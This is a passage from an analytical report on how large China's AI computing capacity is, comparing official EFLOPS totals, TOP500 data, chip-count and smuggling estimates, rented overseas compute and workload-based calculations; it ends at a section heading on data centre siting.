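The highest figure is about 1,800 times the lowest, and all seven are correct. LineShine's 16-bit peak is only about twice its 32-bit peak because it uses CPUs with matrix units. The gap is wider on many AI chips. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, for example, peaks at 19.5 trillion calculations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 trillion in 16-bit, 16 times as many.

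China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) reports MIIT's total for the end of 2024 as 280 EFLOPS, including 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. For the first quarter of 2025, the ministry reported 748 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. China did not build more than seven times its existing AI capacity in three months, so the most likely explanation for the jump is a change of format.

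The figure of 90 EFLOPS fits the old plan, which aimed for 260 EFLOPS in 2024 with 30% of it intelligent, or 78 EFLOPS. The figure of 748 fits a series from the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, which put China's intelligent computing in 2024 at 725.3 EFLOPS, as the *People's Daily* reporter Gu Yekai (谷) wrote. IDC calculates that series in 16-bit terms. The second figure is 8.3 times the first, which is well within the range that a change from 32-bit to 16-bit speeds could produce for a mixed stock of chips. MIIT may have widened its coverage at the same time. Either way, a growth rate calculated across the two figures would be unreliable, as would a comparison of the newer series with China's 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS to judge whether China met it.

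The two bases still appear side by side. CAICT's 2025 report gives 788 EFLOPS of intelligent computing for June 2025, labelled 16-bit. A few lines later it gives a total of 215.5 EFLOPS for the eight regional hubs where the government concentrates data centres, without stating a number format, and classes 80.8% of that as intelligent. The hubs would then have had 174 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in early 2025, nearly twice the national total on the old basis but only 23% of the national total on the new one. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of the National Institute of Data Development as saying that the hubs' share was almost 90% by June 2026. A rise from 23% to 90% in fifteen months is implausible. The earlier figure may cover only the designated clusters inside each hub region, or use another number format.

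### The series since 2025

Since early 2025 the figures at least appear to share a format. Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, reports 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. China Daily (2026) reports MIIT's first announcement of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, and Gao (高, 2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* ("Report: China's intelligent computing ranks second in the world"), gives the same total with a 16-bit label. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that an MIIT vice-minister announced the end-of-March figure of 1,882 in April 2026. A newspaper article by the National Bureau of Statistics, *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) ("Empowering every industry, opening a new chapter"), gives 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, also with a 16-bit label. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing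 capacity by 2030* (2026) reports MIIT's target for 2030.

To convert these totals into chips, divide by the H100's 16-bit peak, which is 989.5 trillion calculations a second without sparsity:

1,590 × 10¹⁸ / (989.5 × 10¹²) = 1.61 million H100s

| Date | Intelligent computing (EFLOPS) | Change since previous figure | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | – | 0.76 million |
| June 2025 | 788 | +40 | 0.80 million |
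| December 2025 | 1,590 | +802 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | +292 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | +303 | 2.21 million |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | +7,615 | 9.90 million |

The conversion assumes that every operator reported the 16-bit peak without sparsity. If they all reported the doubled "with sparsity" speeds from data sheets instead, the total for December 2025 would equal 0.80 million H100s. If the figures were 32-bit, the total would equal about 24 million H100s. That is implausibly high, which is good evidence that the figures are not 32-bit.

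The 1,590 EFLOPS total is also based on the chips' peak speed, not the work they do. CAICT's survey of the industry found that a training run counts as rather good if it reaches 40 to 50% of its cluster's peak. Even if every chip in China had been training a model that well, they would have delivered only about 640 to 800 EFLOPS. The state also cannot direct most of this capacity. According to Global Times, the national computing platform monitors 1,129 facilities and can schedule 110 EFLOPS, about 7% of the total.

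Official bodies disagree slightly on the latest figure. The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the end of June 2026, 10% above MIIT's 2,185 EFLOPS. The difference equals about 217,000 H100s, nearly three times what Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus in August. The institute's head put the increase since December at 50.9%, which is correct if the starting point is 1,590 EFLOPS. MIIT's figures give an increase of 37%.

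Reaching the target of 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030 would require growth of about 40% a year, well below the 177% that MIIT reports for the year to June 2026. China would still have to add an average of 423 EFLOPS a quarter, around 40% more than it added in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

### Why the total doubled in late 2025

The official total rose by 40 EFLOPS in the second quarter of 2025, then by 802 EFLOPS in the next six months. New chips, wider reporting or a changed definition could each have caused the larger increase.

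The number format probably did not change, since the labels are 16-bit both before and after. MIIT also calculated its 177% growth rate from the rise from 788 to 2,185, so it treats the two figures as comparable. The ministry could still have changed which facilities or chips it counts. For example, a new rule that included AI servers in ordinary data centres would raise the total.

New chips surely account for much of the increase, but it would have taken a very large number of them. The 802 EFLOPS equals the capacity of about 1.07 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, more than the 907,000 that Cottier and Bye estimate Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. With the much slower H20 (148 trillion 16-bit calculations a second), it would take 5.4 million chips, twice the 2.7 million accelerators of all kinds that CAICT, citing IDC, reports for the Chinese market in 2024. Chinese firms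 had other suppliers, and operators may have switched on chips that they bought earlier, so a real increase of this size is possible. The official total was 53% higher than the 1,037 EFLOPS that IDC and Inspur had forecast for 2025.

Several details suggest that reporting widened. The rack count grew by about 1.3 million a year between 2021 and 2024. It then rose by no more than 1.85 million in the first half of 2025, to 10.85 million, and by another 2.88 million in the second half. That second-half increase amounts to 7.2 GW of nominal IT power, whereas Rystad expects China to add 8 GW of facility power in all of 2026. Some of the racks added to the count in the second half of 2025 probably existed already and entered the statistics late.

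The government was also expanding its reporting system. The 2023 plan called for better data collection and for large data centres to join a national platform. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that by September 2026 MIIT had announced it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide. As that system spread, it would have picked up existing facilities as well as new ones.

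The later figures allow a rough guess at the size of this effect. China added 595 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026. If it had installed chips at the same pace in late 2025, about 207 EFLOPS of that period's 802 EFLOPS increase, or a quarter, would be unexplained. But installations may have peaked in late 2025, so this is only an illustration.

MIIT could settle the matter quickly by publishing more data, such as the number of facilities behind each total or the growth at facilities that reported on both dates. A revised figure for June 2025 would help most, because wider coverage would raise it too. A breakdown by chip model and year of installation could be compared with sales, and independent chip counts already offer a partial check. Electricity use is a weaker test, because ordinary growth could easily hide the demand from new chips. A million new 910Cs running at 70% of capacity would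 use around 14 TWh a year, or 8% of what computing centres used in 2025.

Local totals provide only a limited check on the national total. CAICT reports that Beijing had over 33 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2024. Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) states that the city added 38 EFLOPS in 2025 and reached 60, which implies it had 22 at the start of that year. Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives 65.5 for Jiangsu at the end of 2025, and CAICT gives 100 for Shanghai that July. Together, these three rich regions would have about 14% of the national total. The rest could well be in Inner Mongolia, Hebei, Guangdong and elsewhere, but checking this properly would require figures from every province for the same date and in the same format.

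### The claim of "dark compute"

In April 2026 the *South China Morning Post* compared MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS with the combined score of the Chinese machines on the TOP500 list and found the official figure more than 6,000 times higher. That ratio implies a combined score of about 0.31 EFLOPS. The article, which The Star republished as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, mentions experts who see a possible "dark pool" of computing power, but says the two numbers are not directly comparable.

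The two figures measure different things. The TOP500 ranks machines by their measured speed on a 64-bit test, and includes only those their owners chose to submit. MIIT adds up the theoretical peak 16-bit speed of AI chips across the country. The ministry's formula has separate categories for supercomputing and intelligent computing, so the two figures may have no machines in common.

The article estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would fall to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS at 64 bits. This alone reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between 380 and 730. Even the lower EFLOPS figure may be too high, because designers of AI chips often leave out most of the 64-bit circuitry. An H20 can do only about 1 trillion 64-bit calculations a second. If China's AI chips were all H20s, their 64-bit total would be 13 EFLOPS.

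The remaining gap is mostly a difference in coverage, which is just as large in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that in August SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone had about 1,100 EFLOPS at 16 bits, or 600 times the TOP500 score of El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer. Companies rarely enter their AI clusters in the TOP500, which is a ranking of scientific machines, so this difference isn't evidence that America has a hidden pool of computers.

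A single submission to the list can also change the ratio sharply. Two months after the article appeared, LineShine, submitted by one supercomputing centre, joined the list with 2.198 EFLOPS. If the other Chinese entries stayed the same, the official total of 2,185 EFLOPS was then about 870 times the Chinese score on the list, down from 6,000 times.

A vice-minister announced the 1,882 EFLOPS figure at a press conference, but there is no way to see which facilities and chips it includes.

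### What the TOP500 did and did not show

The TOP500 is still useful as a record of what Chinese institutions chose to disclose. The list has come out twice a year since 1993, and Chinese centres once competed for first place. Tianhe-1A led it in 2010, Tianhe-2 from 2013 to 2015, and Sunway TaihuLight in 2016 and 2017, so Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* is wrong to call LineShine the first Chinese machine to lead the list.

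China's leading centres then stopped submitting their best machines to the TOP500 list. Dongarra told the *South China Morning Post* in 2023 that, after years of enthusiasm for taking part, they stopped amid rising geopolitical tension and American export controls. The fastest Chinese machine on the November 2025 list was still below 0.1 EFLOPS, compared with the 0.093 EFLOPS TaihuLight had scored nine years earlier.

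Other evidence of faster machines was already public. A Chinese team won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, a major supercomputing award, for simulating a quantum circuit on a newer Sunway machine at a sustained 4.4 EFLOPS in mixed precision. CAICT's 2022 white paper highlights this result but puts all of China's supercomputing at 3 EFLOPS, an estimate CAICT based mainly on the TOP500 and a similar Chinese ranking. The two figures use different numerical formats, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the official estimate evidently left out machines that were missing from a voluntary list.

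LineShine took first place in June 2026, ahead of El Capitan's 1.809 EFLOPS. Its designers had started work in 2023, about three years before it appeared on the list. An analyst who used the list to measure China's ability before then would have underestimated the speed of the country's fastest machine by a factor of more than twenty.

However, first place in this ranking is weak evidence of AI computing capacity. LineShine's 16-bit peak of 11 EFLOPS is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the official national total for the same month. It drew 40 to 42 MW during the test, while 11,000 H100s would need about 16 MW of IT power. LineShine was designed for scientific simulation as well as AI, and it ranked first for its 64-bit performance, which is of little use for training a language model.

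Dongarra's report describes LineShine's processor in detail, including its 304 cores and memory size, but notes that neither the manufacturer nor the fabrication process is public. An analyst would need to know both to estimate how many more such machines China could build.

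## Counting chips and workloads

Analysts can also estimate China's computing capacity by counting the AI chips that Chinese companies have bought, made or rented. In April 2026, Aqib Zakaria published such a count in the first part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part study in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. In the second part, Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China would need for the AI work it does. They compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

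### Adding up the chips

The count has four parts:

compute = legal imports + illegal imports + domestic production + chips rented abroad

Analysts convert every chip model to H100 equivalents (H100e) before adding them up. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the US government restricted them in April 2025. ChinaTalk counts 1.5 million H20s, or about $12,000 each. An H20 has 15% of the speed of an H100, so together they count as 224,000 H100e.

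| Part | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Illegal imports | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most certain part because Nvidia and AMD, as listed companies, publish their revenue. Epoch AI, whose sales data ChinaTalk uses, assigns China all the revenue from the models that Nvidia made for that market. The older A100 was sold worldwide, so Epoch AI can only estimate that Chinese customers bought 10 to 20% of them. Estimates can sometimes be checked against a buyer's accounts. For CoreWeave, an American cloud company, Epoch AI estimated a fleet of 497,000 chips at the end of 2025, which should have earned about $4.9 billion that year. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.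 Epoch AI can't repeat this test for China because it treats the country as a single group of buyers.

Huawei accounts for 78% of domestic production, with 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, but they are slow and add only 70,500 H100e. These H100e figures are based on the chips' speeds on paper. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, cites researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. ChinaTalk counts it as 77% of an H100. At 60%, the 650,000 chips would count as 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

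Legal imports and domestic production total about 4.4 million chips but less than 1.4 million H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* shows why this difference matters by comparing two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of Nvidia's newest, and the other has 7 million, mostly weak ones. Only the country with fewer, faster chips can train the next generation of leading models, because a job spread over many weak chips spends too much time moving data between them.

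The same unit can also understate how useful a chip is for some tasks. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at answering queries because it has so much memory bandwidth. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, the count of legal imports would rise from 460,000 to 1.73 million.

ChinaTalk's range for the total is probably too wide. The lower limits of the four parts add up to 1.75 million and the upper limits to 4.8 million, which is the published range after rounding. Adding the limits assumes that all four estimates are too low together or too high together. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and a rough calculation gives a 90% range of about 2.3 to 4 million. Some errors may even tend to offset each other, because a chip that a Malaysian cloud company can't account for may have been smuggled into China or may still be abroad, where a Chinese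 customer may be renting it, but it can't be in both places.

### Simulating illegal imports

There is no official record of the chips that enter China in breach of American export controls, so analysts estimate the number with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation repeats one calculation many times, each time with inputs drawn at random from ranges the analyst chose. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, built such a model for 2024, which later analysts adapted. The model multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells in a year.

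Epoch AI's version assumes roughly 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, with 204 to 12,000 chips each. One run might combine 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, for a total of 120,000. Other runs might combine 45 sellers with 400 chips each, for a total of 18,000, or 130 sellers with 6,000 each, for a total of 780,000. After thousands of runs, the middle result is the median, and the middle 90% of results form the range.

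The simulation calculates how uncertain the estimate is if its input ranges are right. It adds no new evidence, and the ranges come largely from a few journalists' interviews. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and contacted 25 of them. A *New York Times* reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

ChinaTalk ran its own simulation 200,000 times for 2025 and at first got a median of 240,000 H100e. Then American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to China. ChinaTalk raised the lower limit of its inputs in response, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000. One case could change the estimate this much because there was little evidence from other cases. The indictment is an allegation, and in it prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million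 worth of servers reached China.

ChinaTalk added the CNAS median of 140,000 chips for 2024 to this 312,000 and counted each as a full H100. But CNAS had assumed that about a third were A100s, which are much slower. Epoch AI converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100e, which would reduce ChinaTalk's total for illegal imports from 452,000 to 415,000.

One of Epoch AI's two estimates of illegal chip imports to China through 2025 starts from a list of alleged diversions in indictments and news reports, totalling 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected cases. Suppose 150,000 H100e on the list really arrived. The true total would be about 190,000 if investigators detect 80% of diverted chips, 600,000 if they detect 25%, and 1.5 million if they detect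 10%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, partly because about that share of tax evasion is detected.

The other method starts from sellers inside China and adds an allowance for chips that buyers get by other routes. The list of diversions gave a median of 530,000 H100e, and the count of sellers gave 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the two, giving more weight to the diversions estimate, and published a median of 660,000 with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

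Averaging the two methods narrows the range and, as Epoch AI acknowledges, raises the median. A narrower range is justified if the methods make unrelated errors, but both use several of the same news reports and some of the same cases. If each run had used one method or the other instead of an average, the range would have stayed at roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

Epoch AI's median estimate is 46% higher than ChinaTalk's, mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were Nvidia's newest. Their chip counts are closer, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for ChinaTalk.

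Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. Two countries' customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and some of these servers may also be in the indictments. Still, such a large gap in trade through one country makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

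SemiAnalysis has a higher figure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that over 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If this is IT power, it equals 1.0 million H100e if all the chips are H100s, or 1.3 million at the ratio Epoch AI found at OpenAI's Abilene site, which uses newer chips. If it is facility power, it equals between 0.7 and 0.9 million. The figure probably includes chips that arrived in 2026, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025.

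Even well-documented cases remain in dispute. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000. It later said it had located "substantially" all of them, without giving a number, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Those 50,000 chips account for 111,000 of the 282,000 H100e on Epoch AI's list. Removing them would lower Epoch AI's median estimate by a smaller proportion, because its model already allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Grunewald also relays a report, based on two people, that about 240,000 banned chips moved into China through other companies. If true, that would equal half of Epoch AI's chip count, though the count may already include some of those chips.

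### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries from cloud providers. According to Grunewald, this was generally legal as of November 2026 if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. This rented capacity is the largest of ChinaTalk's four parts and the hardest to estimate.

ChinaTalk ran another simulation, starting from individual projects. The biggest is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. Others belong to Tencent and Alibaba across South-East Asia, and tender documents and news reports point to more in America, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. ChinaTalk then multiplied the result by a factor for undiscovered rentals, which is necessary because a list of known deals is bound to be incomplete, but no evidence supports a particular value for it.

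The deals that become public are small compared with the total. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At 2.5 H100e each, that is 37,500 H100e, and 27 such deals would be needed to reach ChinaTalk's median. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the computing capacity under construction in South-East Asia, on contracts of five to seven years, so a count based on contracts may include chips that nobody has installed yet.

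King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated an upper and a lower limit instead of a best guess. The upper limit starts with the roughly 20 million H100e that chip designers sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing leaves 16 million. Subtracting the about 5 million that serve American AI developers such as OpenAI leaves 11 million, and a closer look at smaller owners reduces this to 9 million. The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, is the amount that news reports and company statements attribute to Chinese customers.

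The two limits differ by a factor of 13, and the upper one is less plausible. Chinese companies would have to rent every commercially available chip to use 9 million H100e. King thinks the true figure is closer to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million is 7 to 20% of the rentable stock. A share of 30% would be surprising, but no public evidence rules it out.

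The cloud companies could say how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, since they know who their customers are. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers, and none would say. The US government doesn't seem to know. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still mapping these rentals in August 2026.

Analysts also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia, so ChinaTalk's article seems wrong to argue that the delay over long distances probably prevents Chinese companies from using the chips for large training runs. Training depends on fast connections among the chips in a cluster, not between the cluster and the company that rents it. A reader of the article suggested, more convincingly, that rules against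 sending Chinese users' data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

### Working back from workloads

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* starts from the work China's chips do. Most of it is inference, or running finished models to answer queries, rank videos or analyse images. Corvino estimates that all of China's inference would keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100 chips busy around the clock.

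Business customers are the largest category of inference, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino extrapolated this figure from American usage. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a year, and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens a year. One H100e handles about 0.8 million tokens an hour by his estimate, so OpenAI's business customers need at least 41,000 H100e. He then added other American providers, largely by judgment, and assumed that Chinese demand is 40% of the American total. This implies an American total of 125,000 H100e, of which OpenAI's disclosure supports only a third.

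Other categories have even less data behind them. Corvino estimates 30,000 H100e for the recommendation systems of shopping and video apps, and 45,000, the figure he trusts least, for surveillance, military and industrial uses. He estimates that the 300 million most casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e, at 1,000 tokens a day each. At the rate he used for businesses, they would need 15,600, so he must be assuming they use much lighter models.

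For training, Corvino started from DeepSeek's disclosure that one of its models took 2.788 million chip-hours. He raised this by half because he thinks Chinese companies understate their use, then estimated how many models the country's developers train in a year. His total is 298 million H100e-hours, or about 71 runs of that size. If a training chip works for four months a year at 80% utilisation, it provides 2,336 hours. The whole calculation is then:

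inference chips = 237,000 / 0.55 = 431,000

training chips = 298 million / 2,336 = 128,000

minimum stock = 431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000

total stock = 558,000 / 0.20 = 2.8 million

The 55% is the share of deployed inference chips processing requests at any moment. The 20% is "whole-fleet utilization", which ChinaTalk defines as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are doing anything at a given moment. Both values come from conversations with experts and other analysts' estimates, not from measurements.

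By that definition, the calculation counts idle time twice. Dividing by 55% already adds the idle inference chips, and the training figure already includes eight idle months a year. If 20% of all chips are working at any moment, the total is the number of working chips divided by 20%. With 237,000 chips working on inference and an average of 34,000 on training, that gives 1.36 million H100e, about half the published result.

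| Whole-fleet utilisation | ChinaTalk's calculation (H100e) | Dividing only the chips at work (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

The published calculation would be right if 20% were the share of purchased chips in regular service. But then four in five of China's chips would be in boxes, in transit, in half-finished clusters or in reserve, which is hard to believe when the companies buying them complain of a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that even Google, which was expanding very fast, had about two thirds of its chips running at the end of 2025.

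The agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates is therefore weak evidence that they are right, although they were produced independently and ChinaTalk suggests that the match means they may be on the right track. The workload estimate could have been anywhere from 1.9 to 5.6 million depending on an expert's guess at how busy China's chips are, and lower still with the other reading of utilisation. That guess may also depend on how many chips the expert thinks China has.

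The calculation also magnifies small errors. It divides by 0.55 and then by 0.20, so each extra H100e of inference work adds about nine to the published total. Corvino thinks business use could need from 20,000 to 70,000 H100e, and that range alone moves the total by about 450,000.

His projections for 2026 show a deeper problem with the method. If inference work grows fivefold in a year, as it recently has worldwide, the same calculation gives a stock of 11 million H100e by the end of 2026, more than China could have obtained. Companies would have to run their existing chips harder or use more efficient models, so utilisation can't stay at 20% while demand grows this fast. A workload estimate may be good evidence of the minimum China needs, around 560,000 H100e on these assumptions, but it is poor evidence of its total stock.

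### Comparison with the official total

Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's count is 1.8 million H100e inside China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese customers owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips by computing power at the end of 2025, or a little over a million H100e, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e gives a similar total of at least 1.7 million. The totals are not independent, because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI.

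The official 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 equals 1.61 million H100s, so ChinaTalk's count is 13% higher. The difference in number format is unlikely to explain the gap. The official figure uses 16-bit performance and H100e uses 8-bit, but the main chips in the count run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, as the H100 does, so their speed relative to an H100 is the same in either format.

A chip count should be higher than a count of working facilities, since it includes chips that are in storage or have burnt out. But the ministry may include older and smaller AI chips that ChinaTalk left out. It is also unclear whether operators report smuggled chips. If they report none, the official total should match the 1.36 million H100e of legal imports and domestic chips, but the official total is 18% higher. If they report all of them and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is right, the comparable chip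 count would be 2.02 million H100e, 26% above the official total. Both differences are well within the errors of either source.

ChinaTalk's lower and upper limits for the three parts inside China add up to 1.15 million and 3.0 million H100e, or about 1,140 and 2,980 EFLOPS. Every total that MIIT announced from December 2025 to June 2026 falls within this range, although the last is 37% higher than the first. The chip count could reveal an official figure that was wrong by a factor of three, but the range is too wide to reveal an error of a third.

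Chip counts indicate that China's official total for June 2025, 788 EFLOPS or 0.80 million H100 equivalents (H100e), was probably too low. Almost all the legal imports had arrived by then. Together with CNAS's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2024, they come to 0.60 million H100e. That leaves 0.20 million for all domestic chips and for smuggling in the first half of 2025, but ChinaTalk counts 1.2 million from those two sources by early 2026. For the June total to be complete, over 80% of that capacity must have arrived or started work after June, even though Huawei had been making both of its main chips since early 2024. An undercount in June would support the explanation that wider reporting caused part of the jump in the second half of 2025.

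### What the factories could have made

Chip factories limit how much domestic compute could exist without anyone noticing. An AI chip needs logic dies, which do the calculations, and usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside them. Production stops when either runs out:

maximum chips = the smaller of (logic dies / dies per chip) and (memory stacks / stacks per chip)

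Memory limits Ascend production much more than the supply of logic dies does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. According to Epoch AI, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. That is enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Even 2 million Ascend 910Cs would provide only 1.5 million H100e, about twice what ChinaTalk counts for Huawei.

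This gives a rough ceiling on what China had at the end of 2025. Adding 1.5 million H100e from Huawei, 0.2 million from other Chinese makers, and the upper limits for legal imports (0.57 million) and smuggling (1.6 million) gives just under 3.9 million, about twice the central estimate. The true figure could be higher, because firms could have obtained more memory than Epoch AI knows of, and smuggling has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper limit even if the model is right. But for China to have a hidden stock of 10 million H100e within its borders, several of these estimates would have to be badly wrong at once.

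Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. Half are a new model, the 950PR, which uses slower memory that is easier to get. Another 430,000 are 910Cs made with what remains of the foreign stockpile and with memory smuggled in 2025. Only 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Together, the 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100e.

Other analysts expect less. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for 2026. If the B300, one of Nvidia's fastest current chips, counts as 2.5 H100e, IFP's range is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Part of the gap could come from the number format, because Huawei's new chip is about five times slower than a B300 at 8 bits but nearly seven times slower at 4 bits.

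IFP also has the most recent estimate of China's total. Avdeev (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud"), relays a *South China Morning Post* report on IFP's October study. IFP estimates that 4.6 million H100e are available to China and expects 8.8 million in 2027, with rented capacity growing from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the 4.6 million total and the 1 million rented are for the same date, China has 3.6 million H100e at home, twice ChinaTalk's total from April.

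It is difficult to account for all of that growth. Adding Huawei's entire 2026 output to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million gives 2.7 million. Legal imports add very little, as Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 Nvidia H200 chips have entered mainland China since Washington allowed their sale in December 2025. Another year of smuggling at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would add 480,000 H100e, bringing the total to about 3.2 million. The remaining 0.4 million could come from other Chinese chipmakers, faster smuggling or a larger stock at the start of the year. IFP's figure is possible, but it leaves little room for error and is well above the official total of 2.2 million H100s for June.

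Memory will limit Huawei's output again once the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs out, which Epoch AI expects in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output would reach about a million H100e a year by 2028. IFP expects China's total compute to grow by about 4.2 million H100e by 2027, far more than Huawei could supply. It expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the country's compute that year. China's stock would then depend mainly on licensed sales, smuggling and foreign rentals, and only the licensed sales appear in company accounts.

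## How state-led building hides and inflates capacity

State bodies and unlisted firms do much of China's data centre construction, so company accounts cover only part of it. Published estimates miss some of what these bodies and firms build. But local officials also announce projects that nobody finishes and open data centres that few customers use, so estimates can as easily be too high as too low.

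### Who builds, and what they publish

State telecom carriers held most of the Chinese market in the 2010s and still own a third of national capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues. The three main carriers are publicly listed, so they must publish accounts, but they don't all give a separate figure for computing. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, which summarises two Chinese magazine articles from November 2024, reports that China Mobile planned to spend 47.5 billion yuan on computing that year and China Telecom 37 billion, while China Unicom gave no figure.

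Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed companies too. Their combined capital spending reached $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. The business magazine Caijing used such spending as a proxy for data centre construction, but a spending total doesn't show where the buildings are or how much power they can supply.

ByteDance, which rents about a fifth of capacity, is unlisted and publishes no such accounts. Its landlords' records would be the next best source. The landlords GDS and VNET, which signed 1.3 GW of large orders in the first half of 2026, report to American investors, but several of the biggest landlords have never been listed. Huawei is also unlisted, and Caijing had to leave both it and ByteDance out of its spending total.

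Local governments and the companies they own buy through public tenders. Caijing found at least 30 tenders for AI computing centres by mid-October 2024, worth at least 27.5 billion yuan in total. ChinaTalk considers this the messiest and least complete part of the data. A tender shows what a city meant to buy, but not whether the equipment arrived.

Everlyn and colleagues also mention heavy investment by the state grid companies, which plan combined capital spending of over 5 trillion yuan from 2026 to 2030. Much of that will go on power lines and substations, so the total is no guide to data centre capacity.

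It is hard to tell who uses a data centre from who owns it. Ma suggests that China's big technology companies may rely on state-backed data centres as much as on their own, so a carrier's data centre may mostly run a private company's AI.

### Eastern Data, Western Compute

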